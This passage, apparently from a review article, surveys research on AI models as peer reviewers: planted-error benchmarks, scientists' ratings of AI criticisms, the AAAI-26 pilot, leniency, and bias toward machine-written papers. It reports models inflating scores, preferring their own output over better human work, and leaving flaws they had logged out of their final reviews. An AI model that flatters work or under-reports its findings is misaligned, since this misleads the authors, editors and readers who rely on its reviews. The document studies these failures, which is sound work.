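The edits to findings are the closest to pure faulty inference, because they leave the paper's numbers correct. Many of the other edits are close to checkable slips. A reviewer can catch an invented 7% gain by looking for it in the tables, and a weakened result by comparing it with text that still describes it as strong. The three systems on the large model found about 10% of the altered findings and 16% to 27% of the other flaws. Each figure is based on 115 papers, so AgentReview's 6-point gap between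 findings and results could be chance, but AI-Scientist-v2's 17-point gap is unlikely to be. ProReviewer did almost equally well on all three types, so not every system shares the weakness on findings. Most of the more checkable flaws still went unreported.

As ProReviewer reads a paper section by section, it logs claims, open questions and notes, and marks each claim as supported, weak or invalid. The log can show where the system went wrong, and the ProReviewer team examined 150 of its misses, 50 for each type of edit.

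In about half of the cases where a result had been changed, the system failed to compare the altered value with the relevant table or figure. In one example, the edited table no longer showed the method beating a rival, but the system still logged the claimed improvement as supported.

In 44% of the cases where the final review missed an unsupported conclusion, the system had recorded the inconsistency in its log. One review listed only missing comparisons and too few experiments, although the system had logged the overstated conclusion as weak. If 27% of these flaws reached the review and the log contained 44% of the remaining 73%, the system detected about 59% of them (0.27 + 0.73 × 0.44), more than twice as many as it reported. The sample is small, so the true figure could be ten points higher or lower. A user could find some of the missed flaws by reading the log as well as the review.

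The log has its own mistakes, though. Two human reviewers checked 172 log entries that the final reviews cited and found that 13% misrepresented the paper. Sometimes the system read a number from the wrong row of a table. In other cases it recorded the numbers correctly but added an explanation that the paper never gave, which is a faulty inference.

The altered findings that reversed cause and effect were the hardest to catch. They made up 12 of the 50 missed findings, and the system mentioned only three of them, vaguely. "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound plausible, so a reviewer has to work out which one the experiment supports.

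### Errors that undermine a main claim

Most of these systems were writing a general review, and a model might do better if told to look for errors. *FLAWS*, a benchmark from November 2025, gives models that narrower task. It consists of 713 altered copies of machine-learning papers, each with one planted error that invalidates a key claim. Some papers appear twice, with different errors.

GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the errors by listing a paper's main claims and rewriting one or more passages to undermine one of them. The instructions asked for a core conceptual flaw that fits its surroundings and that a reader could detect from the text alone. Human checkers judged 110 of 118 sampled errors valid. These errors are therefore closer to faulty reasoning than a changed digit is, although the benchmark does not separate faulty reasoning from simple slips.

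Each model under test receives the paper as a PDF and returns up to ten short excerpts that it thinks contain errors, with the most serious first. It scores a hit if any excerpt matches a passage affected by the planted error. One measure of a match is the number of words that would have to change to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − (word changes needed) / (number of words in the longer text)

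The program also compares runs of sentences within each text, in case a model quotes too much or too little. Either a similarity above 0.5 or a match according to a judging model counts as a hit. These scores agreed closely with human judgements of whether a model had found the error.

| Model | Hit with first excerpt | Hit within three | Hit within ten | Typical number of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
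| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

GPT-5 scored highest, at 39.1%, but part of its lead comes from making more guesses. It beat Gemini by 19 points when ten excerpts counted but by only 3.5 when three did. The test does not penalize wrong guesses, because it has no error-free copies and does not count false alarms. It also scores only whether a model locates the error, not whether it explains it, so a model that highlights the right paragraph for a bad reason gets full credit.

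On the other hand, the errors are unusually hard because the easy ones were removed. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, and early checks reduced these to 1,358, mostly by removing those that GPT-5 itself judged too easy. GPT-5 then searched for each remaining error after being told that the paper contained one. The 726 it found (53%) were also discarded. The 39.1% is therefore a detection rate for errors that GPT-5 had already missed, and is weak evidence of how often GPT-5 would catch an ordinary conceptual mistake.

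In the final test, GPT-5 found 31% of its own remaining errors, all of which it had missed before. Luck may have helped, but so may the more lenient scoring and the use of a PDF instead of the source code. Even so, one unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a model cannot find an error.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

A model can also correctly judge that an argument is flawed but misidentify the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measured these two abilities separately. It used five datasets of long solutions and arguments in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Experts checked the material and, for most of it, recorded the errors in the flawed examples. Five models had to classify each solution as correct or flawed and identify the error if there was one. Another model checked their answers against the experts'.

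The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, all now old. On 191 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at naming the error, possibly because a model can reject a solution by working out a different answer itself, without finding the bad step. A model can rarely do this with a research paper, because nobody knows the answer in advance.

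People show a similar gap. On medical questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, a single clinician gave the right verdict 58% of the time but identified the error in only 34% of the flawed answers. Almost all the models did better than the clinician on both tasks.

Some examples in the programming dataset are especially relevant to reviewing papers because the explanation correctly says whether the code works but gives bad reasons. Models often missed the subtle errors in these explanations, and so did people. The human baseline for naming the error was 26%, compared with 60% on the broader set. The task was hard partly because the human experts often disagreed about what was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that models find flaws more easily when an argument ends in a wrong answer than when it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. If so, a reviewer is most likely to miss a weak argument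 when its conclusion is true or widely believed. For instance, the sleep app may work even though the study of nurses gives no good reason to think so.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Dycke and Gurevych's comparison or *FLAWS* on the leading models of 2026. The ProReviewer test reused the papers from Dycke and Gurevych's comparison, but it used a different measure and tested only openly downloadable models.

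The closest substitute is a separate planted-error test by Nguyen and colleagues, which uses papers from eight subject areas, including economics and genomics. Faulty reasoning is one of its four error types, alongside altered mathematics, false claims and flaws in experimental design or analysis. With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of all the errors and Claude Opus 4.7 found 54.3%. With OpenAIReview, a free program that guides a model through the paper, they found 71.6% and 68.1%. The models may be able to score higher, because Nguyen and colleagues ran them without their reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering.

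OpenAIReview detected 68.4% of planted reasoning errors, compared with 36.8% for a single prompt, while detection of altered mathematics improved less. OpenAIReview checks a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims, so some of the single prompt's failures may have come from losing track of a long argument rather than being unable to judge it. The 68.4% is also close to the best system's rate for all errors, which suggests that the gap between slips and faulty reasoning can become small. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than an author's own bad argument.

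Litvak's test on psychology papers also covers causal inference and whether results apply beyond the people studied. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the test's 100 errors with extended reasoning and 66 without it. The commercial tool Refine was among the best at finding problems with study design, statistics and consistency, but among the worst on causal inference and generalization. So a reviewer can score well overall and still be weak at the kind of reasoning a paper's main claim depends on.

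Newer models are not always better reviewers. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 errors and the older Opus 4.6 found 59, though a gap of that size could be partly chance. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' benchmark on real papers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also had lower recall than the older GPT-5.2, at 27% compared with 32%. Its precision was higher, at 94% compared with 89%, so the newer model may just flag errors less readily.

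Every system missed seven of Litvak's errors, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of the plans the authors had registered in advance, along with their statement that they had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without these, a reader couldn't rule out that the authors had tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked, but no system raised that possibility. Nothing left in the paper was false or contradictory, so a reviewer could only have caught the problem by knowing what a psychology paper should disclose and noticing that it was missing.

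## How good are their objections to real papers?

Models look much better when they choose what to criticise in a real paper and experts rate those criticisms than when they have to find planted reasoning errors.

### Scientists' ratings of 2,960 criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate criticisms of papers from *Nature* journals. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all leading models in late 2025. Each ran as an agent that could open the paper's supplementary files, figures and code, run programs and search the web. The team blocked the publisher's websites so that the agents could not look up the published version or the referees' reports. The agents and the human referees read the same version of each manuscript, from before peer review.

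The prompt limited each AI review to five criticisms, told the model to leave out minor issues, and warned it that experts would check its claims.

The scientists failed a criticism on correctness if any part of its main point was wrong or unclear. They rated significance from 0 to 2. A criticism counted as "fully positive" if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and came with enough evidence. Each scientist also picked the best and the worst human review of the paper. The table gives averages across papers.

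| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The models' criticisms were wrong or unclear about twice as often as those of the best human referee (14% to 18%, compared with 8%). An author should expect about one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be wrong or unclear.

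GPT-5.2 was correct less often than the best human referees, but it made up for this with more significant criticisms. Of its 442 rated criticisms, 384 were correct, and 260 of those (68%) got the top rating for significance. The best human referees had 1,066 correct criticisms out of 1,139, but only 570 of those (53%) got the top rating. (Criticisms rated by two scientists are counted twice.) Many of the referees' other correct criticisms were minor remarks, for example about typos. Referees have good reason to mention these, but the models were told to omit them, so part of the models' lead in significance comes from their instructions.

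GPT-5.2's lead on the combined measure, 60.0% to 48.2%, is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true gap could be anywhere from 3 to 20 points. The smaller leads of the other two models could easily be due to chance.

A reviewer can also raise its share of good criticisms by making fewer criticisms. The best human referees made 544 fully positive criticisms and GPT-5.2 made 259, so an author with only the GPT-5.2 review would have received a higher proportion of useful points but fewer than half as many of them. This may be why the scientists' opinions of whole reviews were less favourable to the model. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of cases, so they preferred the human review slightly more than half the time. For the other two models the figure was 30% to 32%. This is a demanding comparison, though, because the human review was the best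 of up to three written for a *Nature* journal.

The models' advantage was in significance, where the scientists agreed least, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.22 on the AI criticisms. A bias shared by the scientists could have created this advantage, whereas random disagreement would only have blurred a real one. The scientists knew which reviews came from models, and every AI criticism had the same layout of claim, quotation and commentary, which may have made it seem more significant. The models may also have seen some of the papers and referee reports in training, since both were public.

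Repeating this study for every new model would be expensive, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues built an automated version in which a model rates the criticisms. It seems to overrate them. Using mostly the same papers and slightly newer agent software, it rated 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the scientists had accepted 60%. The gap varies by model. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the automated figure was 53% and the scientists' was 50%. GPT-5.4's score of 94% on the automated test therefore does not mean that scientists would accept 94% of its criticisms.

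### Recurring weaknesses

The scientists could also comment freely, and 260 of their comments described a weakness of the AI reviews. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that a model lacked knowledge of what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper left out fitted parameters and simulation settings that an outsider would need to reproduce the result. The expert agreed that they were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because CERN experiments keep such material in-house. In an agricultural ecology paper, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to global projections from statistical models whose main factors explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The expert replied that 36% is impressive in ecology.

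The ecology case is less clear-cut than the expert's reply suggests. Explaining 36% of the variation may be good by the field's standards and still be a weak basis for predicting species losses of up to 89%. A reviewer who ignores a field's habits can waste the authors' time, but can also be right that the field should change them.

In another 46 comments, experts complained of demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. One paper used maps of gene expression in healthy brains to explain abnormalities in patients, and Claude Opus 4.5 objected that disease may change gene expression. The expert called this accurate but not constructive, because the authors could do nothing about it. The objection is useless to an author planning a revision, but it is a fair warning to a reader deciding how far to trust the paper's conclusion.

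In 37 comments, the scientists said that a model had reported something missing that was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a projection of air pollution in China did not correct for climate models' tendency to underestimate fine particles, but the paper had an equation for that correction. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote that a paper on brain scanning did not describe its imaging methods, apparently because the description had no subheading. Kim, Yoon and colleagues blame the agent software, which condenses earlier material when a session grows too long, but they did not test this explanation. An author can usually refute such an objection by searching the paper for a minute, but an editor or journalist who sees only the review has no way to do so.

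The next two complaints were that the three models repeated one another (28 comments) and that reviews were vague or long-winded (24). One review of a paper on scanning technology opened with six paragraphs about biological effects.

A rarer complaint, with nine comments, shows that "incorrect" did not always mean false. Claude Opus 4.5 used a 2024 study to dispute a claim in a 2022 manuscript. The expert agreed with the substance of the criticism but marked it incorrect because the authors could not have known about the later study. Someone checking whether the claim is true today would still want that evidence.

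The scientists also left 132 comments on strengths, most often praising checks of statistics and code. In a paper on predicting which proteins interact, GPT-5.2 found that the code tested successive versions of the model on the test data and reported the best score. This inflates the result, because the best score is partly luck. The paper's main claim was a gain of 8% to 13% over its strongest rival. The expert confirmed the flaw in the code, which a referee who read only the manuscript would have been unlikely to find.

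About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. Of these, 82% were correct, about the same rate as for the rest, though the scientists gave fewer of them the top rating for significance.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The AAAI-26 conference provides evidence from ordinary use, on a much larger scale. Biswas and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to produce its AI reviews in stages. Software first converted each PDF into marked-up text, because the model misread equations and tables when given only the PDF. The model then examined the paper five times, once each for its story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the main contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code when checking evaluations and correctness, and it searched the web for related work when judging significance. It then drafted a review, checked it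 against the paper for unsupported statements, and revised it.

A second model, which did not see the paper, looked for problems such as offensive language or leaked author names, and people inspected what it flagged. This last check did not cover whether the criticisms were right. The team also checked 1,356 references from 100 of the reviews with a detection tool, then inspected the doubtful cases by hand. They found one mistake, a real paper cited with the wrong venue.

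Authors and committee members submitted 5,834 survey responses, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. Their largest advantage was in accurately identifying technical errors (0.67 points), followed by raising new points (0.61), improving the presentation (0.54) and improving the research design (0.49). But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38 points), make technical errors (0.22) and give wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, the most frequent complaint specific to the pilot was that AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

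Among the committee members surveyed, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Baumann and colleagues, who oppose AI-written reviews, cite the survey in support of their position because respondents saw the AI reviews as an addition to human ones, not a substitute.

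The averages should be interpreted with care, partly because authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors are harsher than committee members about human reviews of their papers, this difference alone would lower the average for human reviews. The gaps between AI and human reviews were larger among authors than among committee members. Everyone also knew which reviews came from a model, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Most importantly, the survey measured whether people believed a review had found real technical errors, and nobody checked whether it had.

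In another survey, more respondents found a system's feedback helpful than found it accurate. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that authors could run on their drafts before submitting to ICML or to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. More than 90% of respondents at each conference called the feedback very or mostly helpful, but 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML said it was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. The helpfulness figure for ICML is uncertain, because *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports it as 73.3%, and neither account explains the difference.

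Authors can reasonably like a tool that is often wrong, because they know their own paper well enough to dismiss a bad objection quickly, and one good objection may save the paper. At ICML, 35.4% of authors with theory papers said that the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. A reader who cannot tell good objections from bad ones gets much less from the same review.

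### Errors in published papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker, built on GPT-5, that looks only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. One model lists possible mistakes. A second removes those it classifies as false alarms and marks any that could change a result or mislead a reader.

The team ran the checker on 2,500 papers published by two leading machine-learning conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper. The team then examined all 316 flags in 60 papers that each had at least one potentially serious flag, and confirmed that 263 (83.2%) were real mistakes.

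Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. In one paper, for example, the text gave 500 optimization steps and a table gave 1,000. But the reviewers judged 86 of the 263 mistakes substantive, and some were severe. In a paper on optimal control, the checker found an invalid step in a derivation, and the human reviewer concluded that this mistake undermined three of the four main theoretical results. So a model can catch faulty reasoning, at least when it is mathematical.

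The false flags often came from misreading the page. In one case, the text-extraction software dropped a square root, and the checker flagged the resulting formula. In another, a paper defined *Z* as a vector of probabilities, but the checker still interpreted *Z* as something else, probably because other papers use different letters for such a vector.

The 83.2% may be somewhat too high, because the study's own authors confirmed the flags and papers with a serious flag may not be typical. Even if the figure is accurate, and each flag independently has a 16.8% chance of being wrong, a report with five flags has about a 60% chance of containing at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.832⁵ ≈ 0.60).

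Like any rating of a reviewer's own objections, the figure doesn't measure how many errors the reviewer missed. Bianchi and colleagues therefore ran a separate test, planting 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them.

It also flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the published papers, so knowing that it found a mistake in a paper is almost no evidence that the paper is worse than any other. It flagged potentially serious mistakes less often, in 24% of the papers from one conference, 31% from the other and 36% from the journal.

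These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zubeldia and colleagues, who tested objections to mathematics in machine-learning papers and found 67% of them wrong. More than half of the checker's flags across the 2,500 papers concerned mathematics. If 67% of those had been wrong, at least 36% of all its flags would have been wrong, about twice the share that the human reviewers found. The checker's second pass may have removed many bad objections. The judges also differed, since people assessed the checker's flags, while models with a mathematics program assessed the objections in the other study.

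### Good objections and missed flaws

Dycke and Gurevych found that breaking a paper's logic had no measurable effect on a model's review. This is compatible with scientists accepting 82% to 86% of models' criticisms, because a review can miss a paper's flaws and still make mostly correct objections. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, a single AI reviewer raised only about 36% of the human criticisms that the scientists had rated fully positive. Human referees also miss many of each other's points. Counting all criticisms, one referee raised 26% of another's points, and an AI reviewer raised 27%.

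The tasks also differ in how much choice the model has. When reviewing a real paper, it can criticise whatever it is best at noticing, and almost any paper has something to criticise, such as a small sample or a missing comparison. Dycke and Gurevych altered one link in the argument and gave no credit for sound objections to anything else.

Better models and tools probably explain part of the contrast as well. Dycke and Gurevych mostly tested older models that worked from the paper alone, while the *Nature* study used newer ones that could open the code and search the literature. Tools and staged prompts can greatly increase the number of errors the same model finds. In a test with planted errors, the AAAI-26 system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt.

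Jayaram and colleagues found a similar gap on 29 real errors in equations and proofs, all from papers that were later corrected or retracted. Google's tool found 26 of them (89.7%), and a single call to the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 (55.2%). These were the kinds of error the tool specialises in, and the test did not count wrong objections. The errors were also public knowledge, so some may have been in the model's training data.

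With a single call, Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in the Google test, but it did much worse on a different task with a different prompt and different errors. There, it was given a one-sentence request for a referee's report and found at most 11% of the mathematical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in either field. In the Google test, it had to write a detailed report on errors, and the errors were serious enough to need a public correction.

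## Are models too lenient, and does confident prose sway them?

Scientists accept most of the criticisms that recent models make of real papers, but the scores in model-written reviews are often too generous. Leniency means tending to score work higher than qualified human reviewers do, whoever wrote it. The two older models that Alharbi tested were extremely lenient. They gave every group of ICLR 2026 papers an average of at least 7.0 out of 10, while human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to the clear rejects, 5.4 to the borderline papers and 6.8 to the clear accepts.

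Alharbi also had one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, act as an editor that read each paper with a pair of reviews and accepted or rejected it. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time. A rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6 did exactly as well. Since the averages were around 7, that rule must have accepted nearly every paper.

Newer models can be lenient too. Baumann and colleagues had two of them review 60 ICLR 2026 papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, while the human reviewers gave 4.3. The prompt defined 6 as just above the acceptance threshold and 4 as just below it, so the average score was above the threshold for both models and below it for the human reviewers. The models were this lenient even though the prompt told them to keep "incredibly high standards".

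### Inflated scores and compressed scores

If a model adds two points to every paper's score, the ranking doesn't change, and anyone who knows about the error can subtract it. Compressing the scores into a narrow range does more damage. If a model gives almost every paper a 7, most of the information about which papers are better is lost, and subtracting points doesn't recover it.

Suppose a model's score is *s* = *a* + *bq* + *e*, where *q* is the paper's quality and *e* is noise. Inflation means that *a* is too high. Compression means that *b* is too small, so a large difference in quality produces only a small difference in score. A user could stretch the scale to correct for a small *b*, but that would stretch the noise too, so how well the scores distinguish better papers from worse ones depends on how large *b* is compared with the spread of *e*.

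A measure called AUC (area under the curve) depends on that ratio and is not affected by inflation. For conference scores, it is the chance that an accepted paper outscores a rejected one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 82% and 71% that Baumann and colleagues found for human and AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 are AUCs of 0.82 and 0.71. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, accepted and rejected papers were about 1.3 standard deviations apart in the human scores and 0.8 in the AI scores. The AI scores therefore separated accepted papers from rejected ones, but less well than the human scores did.

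Emi's detector had picked out these AI reviews at the conference. They did not come from the two models that averaged 7.3 and 6.1, and nobody knows which models or prompts produced them. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap narrowed to 0.798 against 0.751. The comparison is also partly circular, because the conference used these same scores to make its decisions. If the area chairs, who recommend acceptance or rejection, gave less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, that alone would have lowered the AUC of the AI scores.

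The correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores looks less damning beside the same paper's figures for human reviewers. At ICLR 2026, the scores of two people reviewing the same submission correlated at only 0.18, and at 0.14 in the sample of 60 papers. Noise might therefore explain the low AI figure, though it would seem far too low for that if reviewers were as consistent as they were at NeurIPS in 2014. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with the human reviewers' at 0.26, and Claude's at 0.12. The sample is small, so GPT-5.1 probably wasn't really better than a human at predicting another human's score, but there is no sign that it was worse. Its scores averaged three points too high, but it seems to have ranked papers about as well as a typical reviewer did.

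### Newer models are not all lenient

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared three newer models on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. The conference had rejected 100 of these, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, its highest category. The three groups covered similar topics, and each model reviewed each paper once. The table gives median scores.

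| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average for each paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were not lenient. Their scores for rejected papers and posters did not differ significantly from the human scores, and they were harsher than the human reviewers on papers chosen for talks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was lenient in every category and gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8. Its median scores for rejected papers, posters and talks were 6, 8 and 8, compared with 4, 6 and 6 for the other two models, which is consistent with a uniform shift of two points.

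No model scored the talks significantly higher than the posters, although the human reviewers did. The models also used a narrower range of scores and never gave a 0 or a 10, so their scores were somewhat compressed at the top. But each human score is an average of several reviews, which can show smaller differences than the single score each model gave.

The models may have had an unfair advantage in telling accepted papers from rejected ones. Alharbi points out that the public copy of an accepted ICLR 2026 paper is normally the final version, which the authors could improve after review, while the public copy of a rejected paper is the one the reviewers read. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had to remove decision information from their PDFs, so they probably used final versions of the accepted papers.

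The clearest case of compressed ratings comes from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had it review papers from three 2025 conferences without telling it to be kind or harsh. It rated almost all the ICLR papers between 6 and 7, whatever the human reviewers thought of them.

People who write reviews with a model's help are much less lenient than that. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, using word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written. They sorted papers by the score of one randomly chosen human review, which they left out of the comparison. For the weakest papers, scores in model-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in unassisted ones. For middling and strong papers, the gap was close to zero. The reviewers may have lowered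 the model's scores, or used the model only to write up their own opinions.

GPT-4o was harsh on a different task, in which Sharma and colleagues gave it all the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked it to write the area chair's summary and recommendation. It recommended accepting 44 papers (19%), while the conference had accepted 107 (47%), including all 44. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the context that people attach to scores. For example, an 8 on ICLR's scale is labeled just "accept", but reviewers give it only to papers they think are very good. A model's leniency on one task is therefore a poor guide to its strictness on another.

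### Do models favour machine-written papers?

A lenient reviewer overrates weak papers no matter who wrote them, but one that favours machine-written text would also rank some papers in the wrong order. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models have this bias. The study used 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and 100 papers that DeepSeek's models wrote on the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1, which had come up with the ideas for the machine-written papers, then simulated the whole review process, playing the reviewers, the authors who reply to them and the area chair.

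The machine-written papers scored 6.21 on average and the human ones 5.94. When paired with a human paper that shared its keywords, a machine-written paper won 66% of the time, lost 26%, and tied the rest. With an acceptance threshold of 6, 78% of the machine-written papers would have been accepted, compared with 49% of the human ones.

The machine-written papers contained no real experiments. Running experiments would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues had the model predict the results. A reviewer who reads only the text may be unable to notice this. The invented results make the preference harder to interpret because they can be as tidy as the writer likes, and the reviewing model may have preferred the papers for their tidy results rather than their prose.

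Li and colleagues also asked people to compare the papers in the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, where the machine-written papers averaged 6.5 and the human-written ones 5.68. The judges preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the machine-written one 33.3%. This is good evidence against the model's judgement in those pairs, but weak evidence about the other 85. The model is most likely to have made a mistake in the pairs with the most extreme scores, so people might agree with it more often in the rest.

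To test style separately, Li and colleagues had a model reword human papers while keeping the content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had reworded 40% of the text. That 0.25 gain is almost as large as the 0.28 gap between the human and machine-written papers, so style could explain most of that gap if the rewording left the content unchanged. The overall patterns were the same when GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3 and a small version of Gemini 2.5 reviewed the papers, so this isn't just DeepSeek's model giving higher scores to papers from its own family.

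Sharma and colleagues studied the same question using real submissions to ICLR 2024 and 2025 and reached a different conclusion. At first they also seemed to find favouritism. Compared with unassisted reviews, model-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

However, the model-assisted papers were also weaker. Unassisted reviewers gave them an average of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for the human-written papers. Leniency towards weak papers can therefore look like favouritism towards model-assisted ones. A reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would exceed the unassisted reviewers' averages by 2.35 points on the model-assisted papers and 1.38 on the human-written ones, and so would seem to favour model-assisted papers by almost a full point.

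Sharma and colleagues therefore took 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review and compared each paper's two scores. The extra leniency toward model-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to 0.10, which could be due to chance. Among accepted papers, they found no significant extra leniency. The reviews that GPT-4o wrote by itself followed the same pattern, with 0.63 points of extra leniency across all ICLR 2025 submissions and none among the accepted papers.

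The analyses could still have missed a modest preference, because few papers were model-assisted and only 29 of those were in the highest quality group. One analysis did find extra leniency of about half a point toward model-assisted papers of middling quality. That may be because a single human review is a rough measure of quality, so the model-assisted papers in the middle group may have been weaker than the human ones they were compared with.

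Leniency can't fully explain the result in *LLM-REVal*, because leniency toward weak papers narrows the gap between weak and strong papers but does not put the weak ones ahead. The two studies also used different kinds of papers. Sharma and colleagues counted a paper as model-assisted if their method attributed more than 15% of the text to a model, while models wrote the *LLM-REVal* papers from start to finish. Models probably give some credit for machine-like prose, but in real conference papers the effect seems small compared with ordinary leniency.

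A model may also favour its own work, which researchers call self-preference. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks at Epoch AI, a research group, and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest models available, so this problem hasn't disappeared as models have improved. The tasks were not peer reviews, but an author who drafts a paper with a model and then asks the same model to attack it should not treat a mild review as independent support.

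### Hedged claims and bold claims

Wang, Liu and colleagues (*When AI reviews science*, 2026) tested whether confident wording sways model reviewers. They took 100 ICLR 2025 papers, 25 from each of four decision levels ranging from rejection to acceptance as a talk. They made three new versions of each paper, with the key claims worded cautiously, neutrally or boldly, and had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 score them from 0 to 10. The table gives the average change from the original paper's score, with 95% confidence intervals.

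| Wording of the key claims | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 (−0.62 to −0.41) | −0.26 (−0.35 to −0.17) |
| Neutral | −0.03 (−0.11 to +0.05) | −0.07 (−0.15 to +0.01) |
| Bold | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.02) | −0.24 (−0.38 to −0.10) |

Bold wording slightly lowered the scores, and cautious wording lowered them with both models. The neutral versions scored about the same as the originals, so rewording alone had little effect, and the cautious versions lost points because of their hedging.

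Wang and colleagues write that the bold versions scored nearly the same as the originals. That fits Gemini better than GPT-5.1, which took off almost as much for bold wording as for cautious wording. Perhaps GPT-5.1 lowered the scores because the claims no longer matched the evidence. The original authors had presumably worded their claims about as strongly as they thought their results allowed, so a change in either direction would make the match worse, and a good referee should mark down an overstated claim.

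Marking down a hedged claim is less clearly a mistake. Wang and colleagues treat it as a flaw that punishes scientific humility, since the paper's evidence is the same. But when a paper's own tables show a clear improvement, saying that the method "may improve accuracy" is needlessly vague and claims a smaller contribution. Human referees might lower their scores too, but the experiment did not include any. The penalty is harder to defend in an adversarial review, where the reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the claim. A cautious claim needs less support than a bold one, so it should be harder to fault.

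Other research suggests that the penalty extends beyond these papers and these two models. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested models that grade other models' answers. Some answers contained epistemic markers, phrases that express how sure the writer is, such as "I am certain that" or "I'm not sure, but". All the judges, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers with these markers, and the bias was stronger when the markers expressed uncertainty. These judges are now old, and grading an answer differs from reviewing a paper, but the pattern is similar to GPT-5.1's penalty for both kinds of rewording.

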